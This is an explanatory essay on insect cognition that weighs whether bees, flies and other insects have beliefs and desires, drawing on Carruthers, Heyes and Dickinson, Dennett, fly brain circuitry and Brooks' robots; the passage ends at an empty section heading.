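# Do Insects Have Beliefs and Desires? Insect Cognition and the Simplest Minds

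## What belief-desire explanation is, and what an insect brain contains

Insects find their way home over long distances, learn which flowers are worth visiting and choose between food sources. In most species, the brain has between tens of thousands and about a million neurons. Philosophers and biologists disagree about how to explain this behavior. Some hold that bees and ants act on beliefs and desires, much as people do. Others hold that simpler mechanisms explain all of it, and that talk of an ant's beliefs is only a convenient way of speaking.

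Suppose a honeybee found sugar water yesterday at a feeder 200 metres north of its hive, and this morning it leaves the hive and flies north. A belief-desire explanation is that the bee flies there because it believes there is food 200 metres to the north and it wants food. The rival explanation, which involves neither a belief nor a desire, is that yesterday's success left the bee with a routine, something like "on leaving the hive, hold this angle to the sun until this much ground has streamed past", and the morning light triggers it.

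On an ordinary morning the two explanations predict the same flight, and their predictions can differ only when something changes. Suppose an experimenter catches the bee at the hive, carries it off in a dark box and releases it somewhere else. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, reports an experiment of this kind by the biologist James Gould. Bees that saw no prominent landmark at the release point flew off on the compass bearing that would have taken them from the hive to the food. This looks like a routine running in the wrong place, but a bee with beliefs could make the same mistake if it still believed it was at the hive.

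The explanations are easier to tell apart when the bee's goal changes. If the bee has stored the information that the feeder is 200 metres north of the hive, it can use that information to fly south when it has fed and wants to get home. If it has only a routine for the outbound flight, it would need another routine for the return. Much of the argument about insect minds depends on how often insects use one piece of stored information for several goals.

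### Belief, desire and representation

A belief, in this debate, is a stored state that represents how things are and guides action together with whatever the animal wants. A desire is a state that sets a goal and moves the animal to act on the information it has. If someone removes a feeder overnight, a bee's belief that it is still there becomes false and ought to change. If there is no sugar, the bee's desire for sugar is unsatisfied rather than false, and the world would have to change to satisfy it. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". It also explains why neither state does much alone, since a bee that wants nothing won't act on its belief about the feeder, and a bee can't work out where to fly from its desire for sugar alone.

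Neither definition mentions language or awareness. As Carruthers points out, people readily say that an ape is poking at a mound because she believes there are termites in it and wants to eat them. They needn't suppose that she has a biologist's concept of a termite, because they are using their own concept to pick out the insects she believes are there. We can likewise use "200 metres north" to describe what a bee believes, even though the bee knows nothing of metres.

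Under these definitions, an animal literally has beliefs and desires if it has distinct information states and goal states inside it, which combine according to their contents to select an action. Successful prediction is not enough to show this, because an observer can often predict even very rigid behaviour by treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, which Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

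Both definitions depend on the word "represent". A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and is used because it stands for it. The wear on a bee's wings increases with the distance it has flown in its life, but the bee doesn't use this wear to decide anything, so the wear represents nothing to the bee. A running total of the distance flown since leaving the hive is a much better candidate. The bee needs the total to know when to stop, and the total can be wrong. Bees gauge distance by how fast the scene flows past their eyes, so unusually close scenery should inflate it.

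### Three separate questions

Three questions about insects need to be kept separate, because a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the others: whether they represent anything, whether they have beliefs and desires, and whether they have subjective experience (whether there is something it is like to be one). A butterfly that lands on a leaf to lay her eggs is using visual information about the leaf. Carruthers is willing to call that perception, but he sees no belief or desire in it, because the egg-laying is innate and sight only guides it. He argues that honeybees do have beliefs and desires, but denies that they have conscious experience. It is also conceivable that an animal could feel pain without having beliefs about anything.

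The same distinctions apply to the evidence. A neuron that tracks which way a fly is facing provides direct evidence about representation, weaker evidence about belief, and almost no evidence about experience.

Some of the evidence comes from spiders, which are arachnids, a separate group of arthropods from insects. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers makes his claim for navigating spiders too, and jumping spiders feature heavily in the debate about planning. Their behavior shows what a small brain can do, but not that any insect does it.

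### Kinds of action

Biologists and psychologists sort behaviour into several kinds, and only some of them invite talk of belief and desire.

- A reflex is a direct response to a stimulus. A honeybee puts out its proboscis, the tube it drinks with, when sugar solution touches its antennae.
- A fixed action pattern is a longer innate sequence that runs through its stages once something triggers it. An Australian digger wasp that meets a small hole in the neck of the tower over her burrow does not patch it but builds another whole tower on top.
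- Associative learning links a stimulus or an action with an outcome through experience of them together. After a few pairings of an odour with sugar, a honeybee puts out its proboscis to the odour alone.
- A habit is a learned response that no longer depends on what the outcome is worth to the animal. A cricket with three days of training on an odour that came with water will still seek out the odour after drinking its fill.
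- Goal-directed action depends on a goal and on information about how to reach it, and it changes when either of them changes. A walking fruit fly that experimenters swing 90 degrees off its course turns back onto it.

A behaviour does not belong in the last group just because it is flexible. Many male crickets sing to attract females, while others wait silently near a singer and try to intercept the females that come. If some of the singers are removed, a silent male may start to sing. Even Carruthers, who favours attributing minds to insects, treats this as an innate programme with a built-in condition. Not all learning is associative, either. An ant that keeps a running estimate of its direction and distance from the nest acquires information at every step without needing a reward.

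Experimenters can use outcome devaluation to distinguish a habit from a response that depends on the current value of its outcome. After training, they make the reward less valuable and see whether the animal's behaviour changes before it meets the reward again in that setting. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews such a test. The experimenters kept crickets without water for three days, then presented an odour together with a drop of water four times, at five-minute intervals. A day later they let the crickets drink as much as they wanted. Given a choice between the trained odour and another one, these crickets showed no significant preference. Control tests ruled out the explanation that full crickets sense less, move less or lose interest in odours.

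Crickets that had four trials a day for three days, however, preferred the trained odour even when they were full of water. The training had to be spread out to have this effect, since twelve trials in one day left the response at least partly sensitive to thirst.

So a cricket's memory of an odour can, for a while, depend on what water is currently worth to it. This doesn't show that the cricket knows how to get water, because the training was Pavlovian. The water arrived with the odour whatever the cricket did, so the cricket had no action to learn about. Some psychologists, including Anthony Dickinson, credit an animal with beliefs and desires only when there is evidence that it represents its own action as the cause of an outcome. Neither the cricket nor the fly that returns to its course has yet met that standard.

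### How many neurons

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has the best-known insect brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the whole brain of one adult female from electron microscope images. They found 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, estimated about 199,000 neurons by breaking brains down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting samples under a microscope. Roughly half of these neurons were in the optic lobes, which process vision. Most of the difference between the two totals is in the central brain, where Raji and Potter estimate about 101,000 neurons and the wiring diagram has about 32,000 lying wholly inside. The wiring diagram is probably the better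 guide because it was made by tracing individual cells.

Ants have fewer brain cells than any bee or wasp of the same size, according to Godfrey and Gronenberg's *Ant brains*, which gives a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 depending on species and body size. One small ant they describe weighs about thirteen times as much as a fruit fly but has half as many brain cells. Their explanation is that ant workers can do without a lot of visual processing because they don't fly and mostly don't depend much on sight.

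*Arthropod spatial cognition* puts the number of neurons in a worker honeybee's brain at about 810,000, some 430,000 of them in the optic lobes. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* repeats another common estimate, 960,000. The usual human figure is 86 billion. Goriely (2024) questioned how well anyone knows that number in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, and Lent (2025) defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Either way, a human brain has on the order of 100,000 times as many neurons as a bee's.

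The number of cells in a brain limits what it can store, but tells us little about how it is organised. Wasps of the genus *Megaphragma* can fly, mate and search for hosts with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer. Two regions of the insect brain matter most for questions about belief and desire, and they have quite different functions.

### The mushroom body

Insects store many of their learned associations in two brain structures called the mushroom bodies, one on each side.

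An odour excites a particular combination of the 51 relay stations in the antennal lobe, the region that receives signals from the smell-sensing cells of the antennae. One path leads from there to the lateral horn, where the wiring is much the same in every fly and probably governs innate reactions. The other leads to the mushroom body and its roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives about six inputs, from a random mix of relay stations that differs from fly to fly. An odour therefore excites a small, scattered set of Kenyon cells, which identifies the odour but does not yet mark it as good or bad.

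A fly learns the value of a smell from experience. The fibres of the Kenyon cells run side by side through a series of 15 compartments. In each compartment they meet output neurons, which carry signals to the rest of the brain, and dopamine neurons, which respond to rewards or punishments. In *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning*, Aso, Hattori and colleagues (2014) identified 21 types of output neuron and 20 types of dopamine neuron, and found that each dopamine type reaches only one or two compartments. This layout suggests how learning happens. Each smell activates its own set of Kenyon cells. If sugar or an electric shock arrives at the same time, dopamine neurons fire in particular compartments and change the synapses between the active Kenyon cells and the output neurons there. When the fly later meets the smell alone, those output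 neurons respond differently, and the fly approaches or avoids the smell.

*Olfactory navigation in arthropods* describes experiments in which chemically destroying the mushroom body eliminated learned aversion to odours but left innate aversion intact.

Only 34 output neurons in each half of the fly's brain carry the mushroom body's results elsewhere, according to *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*. "Valence" is the positive or negative value that a stimulus has for the animal. *A big picture of a small brain* concludes that so few cells are unlikely to pass on a detailed picture of the smell. Their output is closer to an assessment of whether the smell is good or bad. A stored assessment that a smell is good contains much less than a stored fact about where sugar is, so the fly's mushroom body looks more like a source of desires than a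 store of beliefs. The honeybee's mushroom body has far more Kenyon cells than the fly's, with *Dopamine- and Tyrosine Hydroxylase-Immunoreactive Neurons in the Brain of the American Cockroach* giving a figure of 170,000.

### The central complex

The central complex lies across the middle of the brain. It tracks the insect's heading and helps it steer. Its parts include the ellipsoid body (a ring in the fly), the protocerebral bridge and the fan-shaped body. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how three types of neuron in these parts turn a fly towards its goal.

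EPG cells are the compass. At any moment one patch of the ring is active, and the patch moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position gives the fly's heading relative to its surroundings. FC2 cells, in the fan-shaped body, have a similar patch of activity, but its position gives the direction the fly is trying to go. PFL3 cells receive both signals. Each sends its output to neurons on either the left or the right side of the brain that run down to the motor centres, and the comparison of heading with goal guides which way the fly turns.

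To distinguish heading from goal, the experimenters tethered flies on a floating ball, facing a bright bar that stood in for the sun. Flies in this set-up will often hold one arbitrary bearing for hundreds of body lengths. The experimenters then jumped the bar sideways by 90 degrees, as though the fly had suddenly turned. The EPG activity shifted by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 activity stayed put. On the trials they analysed, the flies then turned back to their old course. The experimenters also used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two places in the fan-shaped body. The flies took up headings that differed on average by 166 degrees, close to the 180 or so expected from the anatomy. This second result matters more than the recordings because it shows that the FC2 signal helps to cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

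The circuit could be read as a belief and a desire in miniature, with one signal for how things are, another for how they are to be, and a third set of cells where the two combine. The goal signal can draw on memory. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) had flies walk in the dark along the edge of a virtual plume of cider vinegar, with only the wind to orient them. The flies kept leaving the plume and coming back. When the experimenters removed the plume while a fly was outside it, the fly kept heading in the direction that had previously led back to the smell, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres, though there was no odour to trigger a reflex. While flies were outside the plume, their FC2 cells signalled the direction back to its edge.

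These flies seem to have stored only a direction, not a distance. The FC2 signal likewise gives only an angle to steer by, and a fly could use the same angle whether it was looking for vinegar or keeping a straight course. A desire for vinegar would also have to involve a state elsewhere in the brain that makes vinegar the fly's goal.

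## The case that bees have beliefs and desires

Honeybees are a better test case than a fly holding its course because they remember where particular things are and use that information in several ways. Peter Carruthers built a detailed argument on this in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004). He returned to it in *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), where he also used the hunting routes of jumping spiders as evidence of planning. In both papers he sets out what a mind must contain, then argues that nothing simpler could explain how bees navigate.

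### What Carruthers requires of a mind

A gardener might decide not to water her plants because she believes it will rain. Carruthers uses a case like this to show what we assume when we explain an action by beliefs and desires. We assume that beliefs and desires are distinct kinds of state, since believing that it will rain is different from wanting it to rain. We also assume that they are discrete, which means that one belief and one desire can produce an action while others play no part. The gardener may also want to read a book, but that may not be why she stays indoors.

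Her belief must also have parts. If she thought the rain was coming next week, or to some other town, she would still be thinking about rain, but she would probably get out the watering can. Her decision depends on how the parts of the belief fit together, and on the belief and the desire both being about water. Carruthers calls these requirements "the basic package". An animal has beliefs and desires if it has distinct states of both kinds, and those states are discrete, structured, and cause action through their structure.

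Dennett thinks that only language can give a creature states like these. Carruthers does not require language, consciousness, or the ability to judge whether one's reasons are good. He argues that anyone who wants to add such a condition must explain why our ordinary idea of belief requires it.

### The three diagrams

Carruthers draws three diagrams of how an animal might come to act.

- **The core architecture of a mind.** Perception supplies beliefs, and the state of the body helps to set desires. Beliefs and desires come together in a box labelled "practical reason". This selects one of the animal's action schemata, which are stored patterns for doing things such as flying in a given direction, and the schema drives the muscles.
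- **An architecture without a mind.** There are no beliefs, no desires and no practical reason. Perception and the state of the body act on the action schemata directly.
- **A mind with two routes to action.** This is the core architecture with one more connection, which runs straight from the state of the body to the action schemata. Some actions come from beliefs and desires, and others bypass them.

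The digger wasp *Sphex* seems to fit the architecture without a mind. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The experimenter can make her repeat this many times. If she believes she has just checked the burrow, the belief doesn't affect what she does. Carruthers also includes learned habits in this architecture, so learning alone doesn't qualify an animal as having a mind.

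People often cite the wasp as proof that insects are mindless, and Carruthers answers them with the two-route architecture. People sneeze, cough and screw up their faces in disgust without consulting their beliefs, but nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. A bee could likewise do some things rigidly and others because of its beliefs. This removes an objection but gives no positive reason to think that bees have beliefs, so Carruthers relies on their navigation for that.

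### One belief, two flights

A bee keeps a running total of its own movements and learns landmarks and where the sun should be at each time of day. It also learns from other bees' waggle dances, in which a returning forager indicates the direction and distance of what it has found. Carruthers cites evidence that bees combine some of this information into a map, although his argument doesn't depend on it.

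A bee's goals also vary. A forager has to decide whether to move to another patch, when to go home, and whether to dance once there. It is less likely to dance if the food is dilute, if the site is the farther of two equally good ones, or if evening or a storm is approaching. Carruthers credits bees with perhaps a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. Any of the desires could in principle combine with any of the beliefs, and the result might be a flight the bee has never made.

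In his example, the same belief about nectar leads the bee to fly in opposite directions, depending on where the bee is and what it wants.

| | At the hive | At the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the nectar | It is 200 metres from the hive, 30° west of the sun | The same |
| Belief about itself | It is at the hive | It is at the nectar |
| Desire | Nectar | The hive |
| Action | Fly 200 metres at 30° west of the sun | Fly 200 metres at 210° west of the sun |

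The rule for the outward flight is that if a bee wants something now and believes it lies a certain distance and direction away, it flies that distance in that direction. This rule alone can't take the bee home from the flowers, because its belief gives the position of the nectar from the hive, and it needs the position of the hive from the nectar. Carruthers therefore adds a step. When the bee is at the nectar, it swaps the two places in the belief and adds 180° to the angle, so 30° becomes 210°. The same rule then takes it home.

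This is what he means by states that cause action through their structure. "The nectar is north of the hive" and "the hive is north of the nectar" have the same parts, but a bee that mixed them up would fly the wrong way.

It isn't clear that real bees work out the way home by reversing a belief about where the nectar is. Carruthers points out that a bee can find new flowers, fill up and fly straight home along a line that it may never have flown before. If so, it hasn't been rewarded for taking that line, which counts against explaining the flight as a learned response to a stimulus. But when the bee reaches the flowers, the running total of its movements already gives the way home, so it doesn't need to reverse a belief. To test whether bees can do so, an experimenter would have to take away the running total, perhaps by carrying a bee in a dark box from the hive to a feeder it knew. Even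 if the bee flew home, it might have learned by sight which way to leave that feeder.

The dance is better evidence that one piece of information has several uses. A forager needs the direction from the hive to the food both to fly out again and to dance in the dark on a vertical comb, where the bee's angle from the vertical stands for the angle between the food and the sun. These actions are very different, but both use the direction without reversing it.

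The bee's supposed reasoning also contains nothing about cause and effect, so it would not satisfy Dickinson, who requires an animal to represent its own action as a cause. The rats that he and his colleagues studied seem to do so. When the experimenters made rats ill after eating one of two foods, the rats later stopped performing the action that had produced that food, even though neither action was now producing anything. (They did this only if they had tasted the food again in the meantime, which suggests that they had to learn that they no longer liked it.)

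Carruthers accepts that rats reason about causes, but he doesn't accept that a creature must do so to have beliefs. Someone who wants a beer and remembers that there is one in the fridge sets off for the kitchen without first thinking that walking will cause her to have a beer. In the same way, a bee could know where the nectar is and start flying. The beer example shows that people can act on a belief about a place without thinking about causes at the time. It is less helpful for deciding whether a creature that could never think about causes would count as acting for a reason, because the person in the example is able to think about them.

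### Could simple controllers share the information?

Carruthers considers a simpler design for a bee, which he takes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Instead of a central system where beliefs and desires meet, the bee might have a separate module for each kind of behaviour, each running all the way from the senses to the muscles. By Carruthers' count there would be at least five:

- scouting from the hive
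- returning to the hive
- deciding whether to dance, and dancing
- returning to a food source
- following another bee's dance and flying to the food.

Each module would have to compute directions and distances separately. Carruthers thinks it very unlikely that bees evolved this way, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and the modules would all be doing much the same computation.

This is a good argument against five modules that share nothing. But a bee could compute the direction and distance once and store them for all the modules to read. For example, it might have a single memory slot that contains "200 metres, north". One circuit would steer the bee in the stored direction when it is at the hive with an empty crop (the stomach in which it carries nectar), and another would steer it the opposite way when its crop is full. A third would convert the direction into a dance if the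 bee had come home with a rich load. Nothing would be computed twice, so Carruthers' point about extra brain tissue would no longer apply.

This imaginary bee's memory slot is a reasonable candidate for a representation, since it can be wrong and the bee uses it in more than one way. It is harder to say that the bee has desires. An empty crop switches on the outbound circuit whatever the slot contains. The slot records only a distance and a direction, not that there is nectar 200 metres to the north, so it contains nothing for a desire for nectar to match. A bee like this could appear to have beliefs during ordinary foraging, and Carruthers' argument about duplication gives no reason to think that real bees are different.

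Now suppose the bee remembers nectar to the north and pollen to the east. An empty crop no longer settles where it should go. The bee needs a record of what is at each place and a way for its present need to select the right one. Then the content of the goal and the content of the memory jointly determine the flight, which is all Carruthers' rule requires. This system has the belief-desire architecture even if we describe it as a set of simple controllers with a shared memory. It is hard to say what the bee's short list of places lacks that a belief about the location of pollen would have, though "practical reasoning" may be a grand name for looking up an entry in it.

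It would be evidence of beliefs and desires if bees remembered several places and what is at each, and went to the right one when their needs changed, without having to learn a new response. Carruthers suggests that a forager whose nectar site was running out might fly directly to a pollen site it had found earlier, if the hive was short of pollen. That would be the right kind of behaviour, but he doesn't cite an experiment that shows it.

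### The foragers that wait for news

Carruthers sees a version of this problem. A dance indicates only a direction and a distance. Bees following the dancer learn what is there by sampling what it has brought back. The taste of nectar may therefore just trigger a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates, without the bee's desire having to combine with a belief that there is nectar at a particular place.

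His first reply is that bees weigh distance and value together. They don't dance for rich sources that are too far away, and they ignore dances for such sources. He also mentions a claim that bees reject dances for food in the middle of a lake. But a bee could combine distance and value without any belief about nectar. If sweetness raised its readiness to fly, distance lowered it, and the bee left the hive whenever that readiness passed some threshold, it would behave as he describes.

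In the 2007 paper he adds a case that is harder to explain away, from the biologist Thomas Seeley's work on honeybee colonies. A group of bees has been foraging at a site where the nectar runs out towards the end of the day. The next morning most of the group stay near the dancers and follow the dances, but they don't return to the site or let other bees recruit them to other sites. A few of them occasionally go out to check the old site. When a dance indicates nectar there again, perhaps because the flowers have opened or an experimenter has refilled the feeder, the waiting bees go back to work.

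If tasting nectar triggered a flight to wherever the dance pointed, these bees would leave after the first good dance they came across. They must have kept something from the day before that makes one location special. Carruthers argues that it can't be a belief that there is nectar at the site now, because then they would fly there. He concludes that they believe there *was* nectar 200 metres away in a certain direction. A dance for the same place leads the bee to believe there is nectar there now, and its desire for nectar then leads it to fly there.

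The behaviour does not seem to require a belief about the past. A bee could store the location with a marker that means "don't go", and remove the marker when a dance matched the location, without representing anything as past. Carruthers is cautious here and writes only that we "seemingly" have to credit the bees with a representation of time. The bees may not need to compare the dance with a remembered location either. If the returning forager smells of the old flowers, its scent might be enough to send the others out.

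Even if the reading with a marker is right, the bees keep information about a place overnight without acting on it, then use it when other information arrives, which is not how a habit works. This matters more to the question of belief than whether bees represent the past as past.

### Tye's route from belief to experience

Michael Tye had already argued in "The Problem of Simple Minds" (1997) that honeybees have beliefs and desires, but his aim was to find out which animals are conscious. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a state is an experience if it carries information about the body or the world that is ready to directly affect the creature's beliefs and desires. To know which creatures are conscious, we therefore need to know which have beliefs and desires for their senses to affect. The theory implies that plants feel nothing, because they have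 no beliefs or desires.

*Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* quotes Tye's account of belief. On this account, an animal has a perceptual concept if it has acquired a memory through its senses and can retrieve it to tell things apart. It has perceptual beliefs if it applies such concepts to what it encounters and the resulting states interact in simple rational ways in response to its needs. Tye compares these beliefs to inner maps that the animal steers by. He thinks caterpillars don't have them, because a stimulus triggers each of their few behaviours automatically. He thinks honeybees do, because they learn landmarks, distinguish colours and shapes to get rewards, and even seem to anticipate where a moving feeding tray will be next. He concludes that there is something it is like to be a bee, which the paper disputes.

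Carruthers agrees with Tye that bees have beliefs, but disagrees with him about their experience. Tye looks for flexible, learned behaviour that depends on an inner representation, and bees provide many examples. Carruthers wants evidence that separate information states and goal states combine according to their contents. This stricter standard is necessary because the crickets whose interest in an odour depended on thirst might pass Tye's test but would not pass Carruthers'.

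### What Carruthers' later work changes

In *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers (2025) argues that the belief-desire model of human action is only partly right, because much of what people do falls outside it. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers explains that a professional tennis player starts his return before he is conscious of the ball's path, but may say afterwards that he saw the topspin and decided to drive the ball down the line. Similarly, a hiker who runs when a bear appears may say that she wanted to get to safety. According to Carruthers' *illusions of intentionality* (2025), she is wrong, because her appraisal of the danger produced an automatic urge to run, and she had no goal in mind.

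This is easy to reconcile with the case for bees, because the two-route architecture already allows some actions to bypass beliefs and desires. People also take the direct route more often than they suppose, so a bee's automatic behaviour sets it apart from them less than it seemed to. But if people can mistake their own urges for the pursuit of a goal, as in the hiker's case, they can certainly make the same mistake about a bee's. This weakens the argument that bees have beliefs because they look purposeful, though it does not much affect the argument from their use of one memory in several actions.

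Carruthers has also revised his account of belief. In *Belief and Knowledge*, he argues that a juror who weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty has often formed an intention rather than a belief, since she has committed herself to thinking and acting as though the defendant were guilty. This excludes some of what philosophers usually call belief, but he never claimed that bees have beliefs of that kind. Stored memories still count as beliefs, including a bee's memory of where it found nectar.

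The new view makes a real difference to the account of desire. According to Carruthers' chapter *Decision-Making and Goals* (2025), the ordinary notion of desire covers two very different kinds of state. One is a goal or intention, which results from a decision. The other is a desire in the emotional sense, which Carruthers describes in *Pleasure and Desire* as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. This pleasure need not be conscious. When someone considers doing something, the parts of the brain that assess value respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how she represents the outcome, and she decides by comparing such values.

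On this view, a desire represents something as good for the creature, so it can be mistaken, as a belief can. A bee that wanted poisonous nectar would be mistaken even if it found the nectar and drank it. Only the resulting intention and any urge to act require the world to change in order to be satisfied.

The "desire" in the bee's two inferences requires much less than this. It is whatever makes the bee head for nectar rather than the hive, and in Carruthers' later terms it looks more like a goal. Carruthers does not limit pleasure and displeasure to people. In *On Valence*, he reports a growing view that they are the common currency of intuitive decisions in other animals too. A simple example might be the output of a fly's mushroom body, which in effect classifies a smell as good or bad. But the fly is responding to a smell that has already reached it. To desire nectar in the 2025 sense,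 a bee in the dark hive would have to represent nectar it is not yet tasting and attach a value to it. Its ability to fly to the right place does not show whether it does this.

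## The case against, and the tests each side proposes

Carruthers' case that bees have beliefs and desires rests mainly on how they find places. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson think this is not enough. In 1990 they argued that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire unless experiments support both parts of the explanation. The animal must act because it believes the action causes a certain outcome, and because it wants that outcome.

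Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended this standard by pointing out how readily people see purposes in nature, even in a sunflower that turns towards the light. Evolution also fits an animal's automatic responses to its usual surroundings, where they can look like sensible choices. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to put the animal in a situation where these responses no longer work.

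### Knowing what an action does

Rats do well in such experiments. Carruthers describes studies in which rats pressed a lever less often as the causal connection between pressing and reward grew weaker. Rats even share an illusion with people, as both go on acting as though pressing worked if a sound accompanies the rewards that arrive without a press.

Pigeons can do badly when they have to stop pecking to get food. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Since the signal no longer led to food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. This brought the food back, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

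The pigeon got no food while it was pecking. It returned to pecking because of food that came when it held back, which makes no sense if it was acting on a belief about what pecking does. This counts against what the critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested, that an animal in this position might get food often enough to keep believing that its action worked. A bee that approaches blue flowers because blue has been paired with nectar could be much like this pigeon.

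Failing a test of this kind doesn't prove that an animal has no beliefs or desires. When experimenters switched rats from hunger to thirst, the rats changed how they worked for sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might have concluded that rats without that experience were not acting on a desire.

José Luis Bermúdez set a similar standard in *Thinking without Words* (2003). Butterfill (2004) explains in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez* that Bermúdez credits animals with thought only if their decisions involve both structured representations and reasoning about the consequences of their actions. Rats and tool-using ravens meet this standard, but most animals that merely find their way around do not.

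Bermúdez offers a useful way to identify what an animal's belief is about. He takes its content to be whatever would have to be true for the associated desires to be satisfied. For example, if a hungry bee flies 200 metres north, the flight will succeed only if there is food there, so on this account the bee believes that there is food there. We can use the account to work out what a bee's belief would be about if it had one, but not to show that it has one.

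### Are spatial means enough?

In his review of Bermúdez' book, Carruthers objects to an assumption he also finds in Dickinson's work, that any action that doesn't come from reasoning about causes must be innate or a product of conditioning. Navigation is often neither, because knowing where something is can be enough to set off for it, as in his example of fetching a beer.

Carruthers also gives examples of animals that change how they behave toward a place without practising a new response. Birds that hide seeds can remember hundreds or thousands of locations for months, and they generally don't go back to one they have emptied. He also reports that rats explored a maze and found food in both a small dark room and a large white one. The next day, somewhere else, experimenters fed them in a large white room and gave them shocks in a small dark one. Back in the maze, the rats went straight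 to the white room.

This is a good reply to the demand for causal beliefs. It's hard to see why an animal that combines what it wants with what it knows about places should count as mindless just because it has no thoughts about causes. But the reply doesn't remove the other half of Heyes and Dickinson's standard, that an animal's behavior must respond to changes in how much it values its goal. The rats in the maze responded when the value of each kind of room changed. An insect that kept flying to a food it no longer valued would not be acting on a desire for that food.

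Heyes and Dickinson are also right about what counts as evidence. They argue that we can know a bee's "cognitive map" means something to the bee, and not just to the scientist, only if it controls behaviour that is rational given what the map represents. Carruthers can accept this without accepting that the behaviour must involve causal reasoning. An experimenter can move the bee or the feeder and see whether the bee's next flight makes sense given what it has had a chance to learn.

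### Dennett and the price of a belief

Daniel Dennett thinks there is less to discover here than either side supposes. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a system such as a thermostat will do. We can work from the physics of its parts (the physical stance), assume it will do what its makers designed it to do (the design stance), or suppose that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder (the intentional stance). Dennett thinks talk of beliefs is justified when it predicts behaviour well and the other methods are too laborious, and that there is no further question of whether the system "really" has beliefs. He doesn't think this makes beliefs fictions, because the patterns that allow the predictions exist whether or not anyone notices them.

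Realists, who think beliefs are states inside an animal that cause its behavior, consider the usefulness of the intentional stance too weak a standard for belief. Carruthers complains that this standard makes it almost trivial that insects have beliefs, because the stance is obviously useful for predicting what they do.

A single piece of behaviour also fits many combinations of belief and desire. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and the other way round. We could say the thermostat wants 20 degrees and judges the temperature correctly, or that it wants 25 and always thinks the room is five degrees warmer than it is. It would switch the heating on at the same moment either way, and nothing inside it makes one description better than the other. Realists want to know whether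 a bee has two separate states, a belief and a desire. An experimenter might be able to change them separately, the desire by feeding the bee and the belief by letting it discover that the feeder has moved.

Dennett could answer that these differences affect prediction too. The imaginary bee with a single memory slot, for example, couldn't go back to an older pollen site when the colony ran short, so someone who credited it with beliefs about several places would mispredict its flight. So in practice, Dennett and the realists have reason to run the same experiments. They would still disagree about two animals that behaved alike in every situation but worked differently inside.

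Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, suggests that the word "belief" covers two things: a pattern of tendencies to act, think and feel as though something were true, and an inner state that helps to produce such a pattern. An insect could have some of the pattern without the inner state. Carruthers' claim about bees concerns inner states, so showing that bees fit the pattern would not be enough to establish it.

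It is also unclear how separate beliefs would have to be in an insect's brain. Carruthers requires beliefs to be discrete and structured, but Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, points out that a neural network can spread everything it has learned across the same connections. He describes a network built by Jeffrey Elman and trained on sentences in which "boy" appeared only as the subject. It could still predict "boy" after "the girl talks to", because it had learned that "boy" otherwise behaves like "girl" and "man". So behaviour that seems to need separate, reusable parts doesn't prove that the system stores them separately.

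Calvo Garzón also argues that if bees have minds by Carruthers' standard, then plants do too, which he takes as a reason to doubt the standard. But to meet it, a plant would have to combine stored information with changing goals, and flexible growth alone wouldn't show that. His point about storage is harder to answer. Memories of different smells share the same few output neurons in the fly's mushroom body, so insect memories may be only partly discrete.

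### Robots without a central store

Rodney Brooks, whose approach Carruthers rejected as a model of the bee, showed how much a machine can do without a central store of beliefs. In the 1980s he began building robots with layers of control. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. Each layer linked sensors directly to movement, and the higher layers could override the lower ones.

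In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), Brooks describes Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of the control system drove Herbert up to a can but didn't send the arm a message that the can was there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert took that away too. No part of the robot held a belief that there was a can on the desk or a desire to collect it, though an onlooker might say that Herbert had both.

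Herbert shows why insects shouldn't be judged by how purposeful they look, but its can-collecting depended on what its sensors were picking up at the time. That makes it a poor model of honeybees, which remember the location of a feeding site overnight and return when they get news of it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009), treats the ability to represent things that are not prompting the thought as one mark of conceptual thinking. But Brooks' design doesn't rule out memory. Maja Matarić, working in his laboratory, built a layered robot called Toto that stored landmarks and could find its way back to them. So whether stored information can serve different goals matters more than whether control is layered.

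### The wasp that wouldn't learn

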